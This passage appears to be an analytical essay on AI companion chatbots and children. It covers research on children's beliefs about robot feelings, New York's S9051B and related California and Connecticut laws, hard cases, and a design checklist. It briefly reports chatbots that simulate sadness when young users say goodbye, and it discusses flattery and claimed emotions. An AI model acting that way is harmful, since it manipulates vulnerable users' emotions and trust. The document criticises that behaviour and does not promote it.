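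Children don't reliably outgrow the belief that a robot has feelings. In 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children aged nine, twelve and fifteen spend about 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie, which an experimenter then put in a closet despite its objections. Most of the children thought Robovie had feelings and could be a friend. The fifteen-year-olds were less likely to think so than the younger children, but more than half still saw it as something like a person.

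Adults can let a child pretend to feed a toy bear without telling her that it can't eat. They should promptly correct a false belief about the toy if she sincerely asks about it, or if the belief makes her keep secrets, feel guilty, give up sleep or friends, or trust the toy about something dangerous. If she's already crying, they should comfort her before explaining.

The correction works best when it addresses the child's particular mistake. A four-year-old who won't go to nursery because her toy bear will be lonely needs to hear "Toys don't get lonely", and it may help her to put the bear to bed before she leaves. A demonstration may help a nine-year-old, since the Amsterdam experiments changed beliefs about a robot's mind in children of about that age. A fourteen-year-old may care more about who wrote the character and what the company earns when she stays up late using it. The toy also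 has to give the same answer as the child's parents, or it will undo their explanation.

### New York's S9051B

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to anyone under 18. Several concern content that few people would defend, such as promoting suicide or describing sexually explicit conduct. The ones that matter most for emotional design forbid a chatbot to:

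- suggest that it is a real or fictional character that is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions";
- state or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure;
- present its output as a personal opinion or an emotional appeal, even when the user asks for one;
- engage in flattery or sycophancy;
- raise the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what the user said;
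- use information about the user's health, wellbeing or personal matters that the user gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
- deceive minors about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature".

The law counts an output as deceptive if it tends to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones, even if nobody intended to deceive them. This standard is close to the Sharkeys' definition and stricter than Sorell and Draper's. The law also treats the absence of sentience as settled. "Experts disagree about whether programs like me could feel anything" may be a fair answer to an adult, but an operator would take a risk by giving it to a nine-year-old in New York. "I'm a computer program, and I wasn't waiting for you" is safer and easier to understand.

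The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, so it applies to general assistants as well as companions. It exempts customer service and some research or technical tools if they can't respond on other topics. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The law makes no exception for parental consent.

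An operator may offer these features to adults only after establishing that they are adults, and it can't rely on a user's word until the attorney general issues rules on the method. This means the talking care robot can't remind its 75-year-old owner of a tablet she told it about yesterday until the company has checked her age. The company must offer more than one way to check, including one that either needs no government document or keeps her anonymous. If the owner has dementia, the installer should complete the check on the first day with a relative's help, because she could miss a dose if the robot's memory stays locked until she passes a test.

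Legislators changed the bill considerably. The January version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), also banned the pronouns "I", "my" and "me", and banned flattery only when a chatbot put it above the user's safety. An amended version under the same title removed the pronoun ban and injured users' right to sue, but extended the flattery ban to all flattery. Dropping the pronoun ban was sensible, since people respond socially even to machines that never say "I".

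### California and Connecticut

California regulates the operator's process. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that the law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September requires developers to assess a chatbot's risks to children, show how they tried to remove them, and submit to an independent audit. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, identifies the law as SB 1119 and says it generally asks for "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) records that an earlier version passed the state Senate 39 to 0.

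Connecticut's rule is narrower. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the rule requires a reminder every three hours for all users and reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when someone asks directly.

The three states treat the greeting "I missed you" differently. Saying it to the grandson breaks New York's rule because missing someone is a human emotion. In California, the company would have to show that it had considered how such a greeting affects children and had acted reasonably. Connecticut's rule against claiming to be human wouldn't prohibit it.

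Under New York's approach, a writer knows which sentences to remove, while California's auditors, if they are good, may catch harms that no legislator thought of. New York's law is also harsher on rare mistakes. It refers to design features that produce a banned output "at any point" in an interaction, and Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, considers it uncertain whether a single unexpected reply is enough. If a chatbot sends minors a million replies a day and one in 10,000 breaks a rule, penalties for those 100 replies could in theory reach $2.5 million a day if a court counted each one. A company could argue that a freak reply isn't a design "feature", but no court has yet ruled on this.

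### Two hard cases

The Forum's examples, which Brinsa also reports, test whether the New York rules forbid things that children need.

A child tells a chatbot that somebody at school is hurting him, and it replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The Forum asks whether this reply is encouragement or banned flattery. Flattery may be the lesser problem. Pride is a human emotion that people normally feel about someone they have a relationship with, so the reply risks breaking at least two other rules. It also isn't true of the chatbot in any sense its maker can support.

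The boy still needs encouragement, and a cold answer might teach him not to tell anyone again. The chatbot could say, "Telling someone can really help. What's happening to you isn't your fault. Which grown-up could you tell today?" This responds to what he said without claiming that the chatbot feels proud. A very strict reading of the law might treat "isn't your fault" as a personal opinion, but enforcing it that way would defeat its purpose of protecting him. The company should also check which wording makes children more likely to speak to an adult, since that matters more than whether they liked the reply.

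A child tells a chatbot on Monday that she is allergic to peanuts, and on Tuesday she asks it about a chocolate bar that contains them. The allergy is health information from an earlier session, and the text of the law makes no exception for benign purposes, so the law appears to forbid the chatbot to use that information even to warn her.

Designers can avoid most of the danger by having the chatbot tell everyone who asks about that bar that it contains peanuts and can make people with an allergy seriously ill. They could also let a parent enter allergies at setup. The ban covers information "acquired from the user", so a parent's entry may fall outside it, though the attorney general could disagree. But neither method helps when a child asks a vaguer question, such as what to bake for a party, and the chatbot suggests peanut biscuits. The legislature could fix this with an exception for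 urgent safety warnings. The ban would still stop a chatbot from asking a child on Tuesday about the crush she confided on Monday, which is the sort of memory that makes it seem like a friend.

### The sponsors' reasons and the industry's objections

The sponsors of New York's bill on chatbots and minors wanted to regulate the imitation of friendship itself. In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez says that companion chatbots are endangering young people and that delay exposes more of them to exploitation. Brinsa reports that her memo on the bill describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them. De Freitas and colleagues audited how popular apps respond to goodbyes and found the same behaviour, but their experiments on its effects used adults.

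Common Sense Media, which helped to write the bill, says it covers general assistants because a child who has used a chatbot for homework and then turns to personal matters is more likely to take its replies as advice from a trusted friend. That is plausible, and it fits the case that the Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, cited. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that Bores wanted to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged part in his suicide. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously.

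The technology industry mostly objects to the law's breadth. CCIA (2026), a trade association, told legislators that the definitions were too vague for a business to know in advance whether it complied. CCIA expected the bill to eliminate adaptive tutors and special-education tools that motivate pupils through emotion, and to push teenagers towards foreign or underground services. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, adds that the law raises First Amendment free-speech concerns.

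The complaint about vagueness is the strongest. The law doesn't define "flattery", and "well done" after a correct answer could be flattery or feedback. The concern about tutors is partly right. The law would probably allow a tutoring chatbot to store the fact that a pupil got fractions wrong, but perhaps not that she said she was dyslexic, unless a teacher enters it. A ban on fictional characters with human emotions could also stop a history app from voicing a frightened evacuee, even if every child in the class knows the story is fictional. CCIA's worry about narrow customer-service tools is weaker, because the final exemption for them addresses much of it. CCIA also offers no evidence on how many teenagers would move to underground apps.

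CCIA also wanted to protect only children under 13. That would have left out Raine, who was 16, and the fifteen-year-olds who thought Robovie had feelings. A better compromise would be to relax some rules with age, for instance by letting older teenagers use clearly labelled fiction. CCIA and the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* argued that the state should first see how its 2025 companion law worked. But a child learns from the notices in that law only that the chatbot isn't human, and not whether it loves her.

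*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for a technology-policy think tank, favors parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Parents know things about a child that no operator knows, but parental controls can fail. In a small test that Brinsa describes, two of four parents' accounts linked to ChatGPT received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Parental controls also can't help a child whose parents never set them up, so a safe default has to come first.

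### A decision procedure

A team can use these steps for any product that a child or a person with dementia might plausibly use, whatever its recommended age.

1. **Start in the restricted mode.** The care robot treats an unfamiliar voice as a child's. It makes no claims of feeling and brings up nothing personal from earlier conversations. The company unlocks other features for the owner after checking her age.
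2. **Write down what a believer might do.** If she took the feature completely seriously, would she keep a secret, miss a meal or a tablet, spend money, or stay at home to look after the machine? If so, remove the feature without waiting to see how often it happens.
3. **Try the plainest version that might work.** For a seal, that means switching it off, and for a greeting it means a warm sentence without a claimed feeling. Keep the emotional version only if it does noticeably more for the user herself. Longer sessions and less work for staff don't count.
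4. **Check what the law forbids for children.** In New York, a parent's permission doesn't make a banned feature lawful. If the robot can't tell the grandson from his grandmother, the feature has to go for both of them while he is there.
5. **Ask the right person, and keep asking the user.** An adult who understands the feature decides for herself. Otherwise, somebody with no financial interest decides, guided by what she wanted before and what she seems to enjoy now. A child needs a parent's agreement as well as his own. Either user can end a session by turning away.
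6. **Agree on the answer to "Is it alive?"** Staff, parents and the machine should all give the same short, true reply. Test it on tired and upset users as well as cheerful ones, and ask them afterwards what they think the machine does when they leave.
7. **Name the result that would end it.** Review the feature after two weeks and again after three months. If the grandson starts hiding things from his parents for the robot's sake, or his grandmother won't go out because it would be alone, take the feature away gradually and have a person she knows keep her company at the time of day when she used it most.
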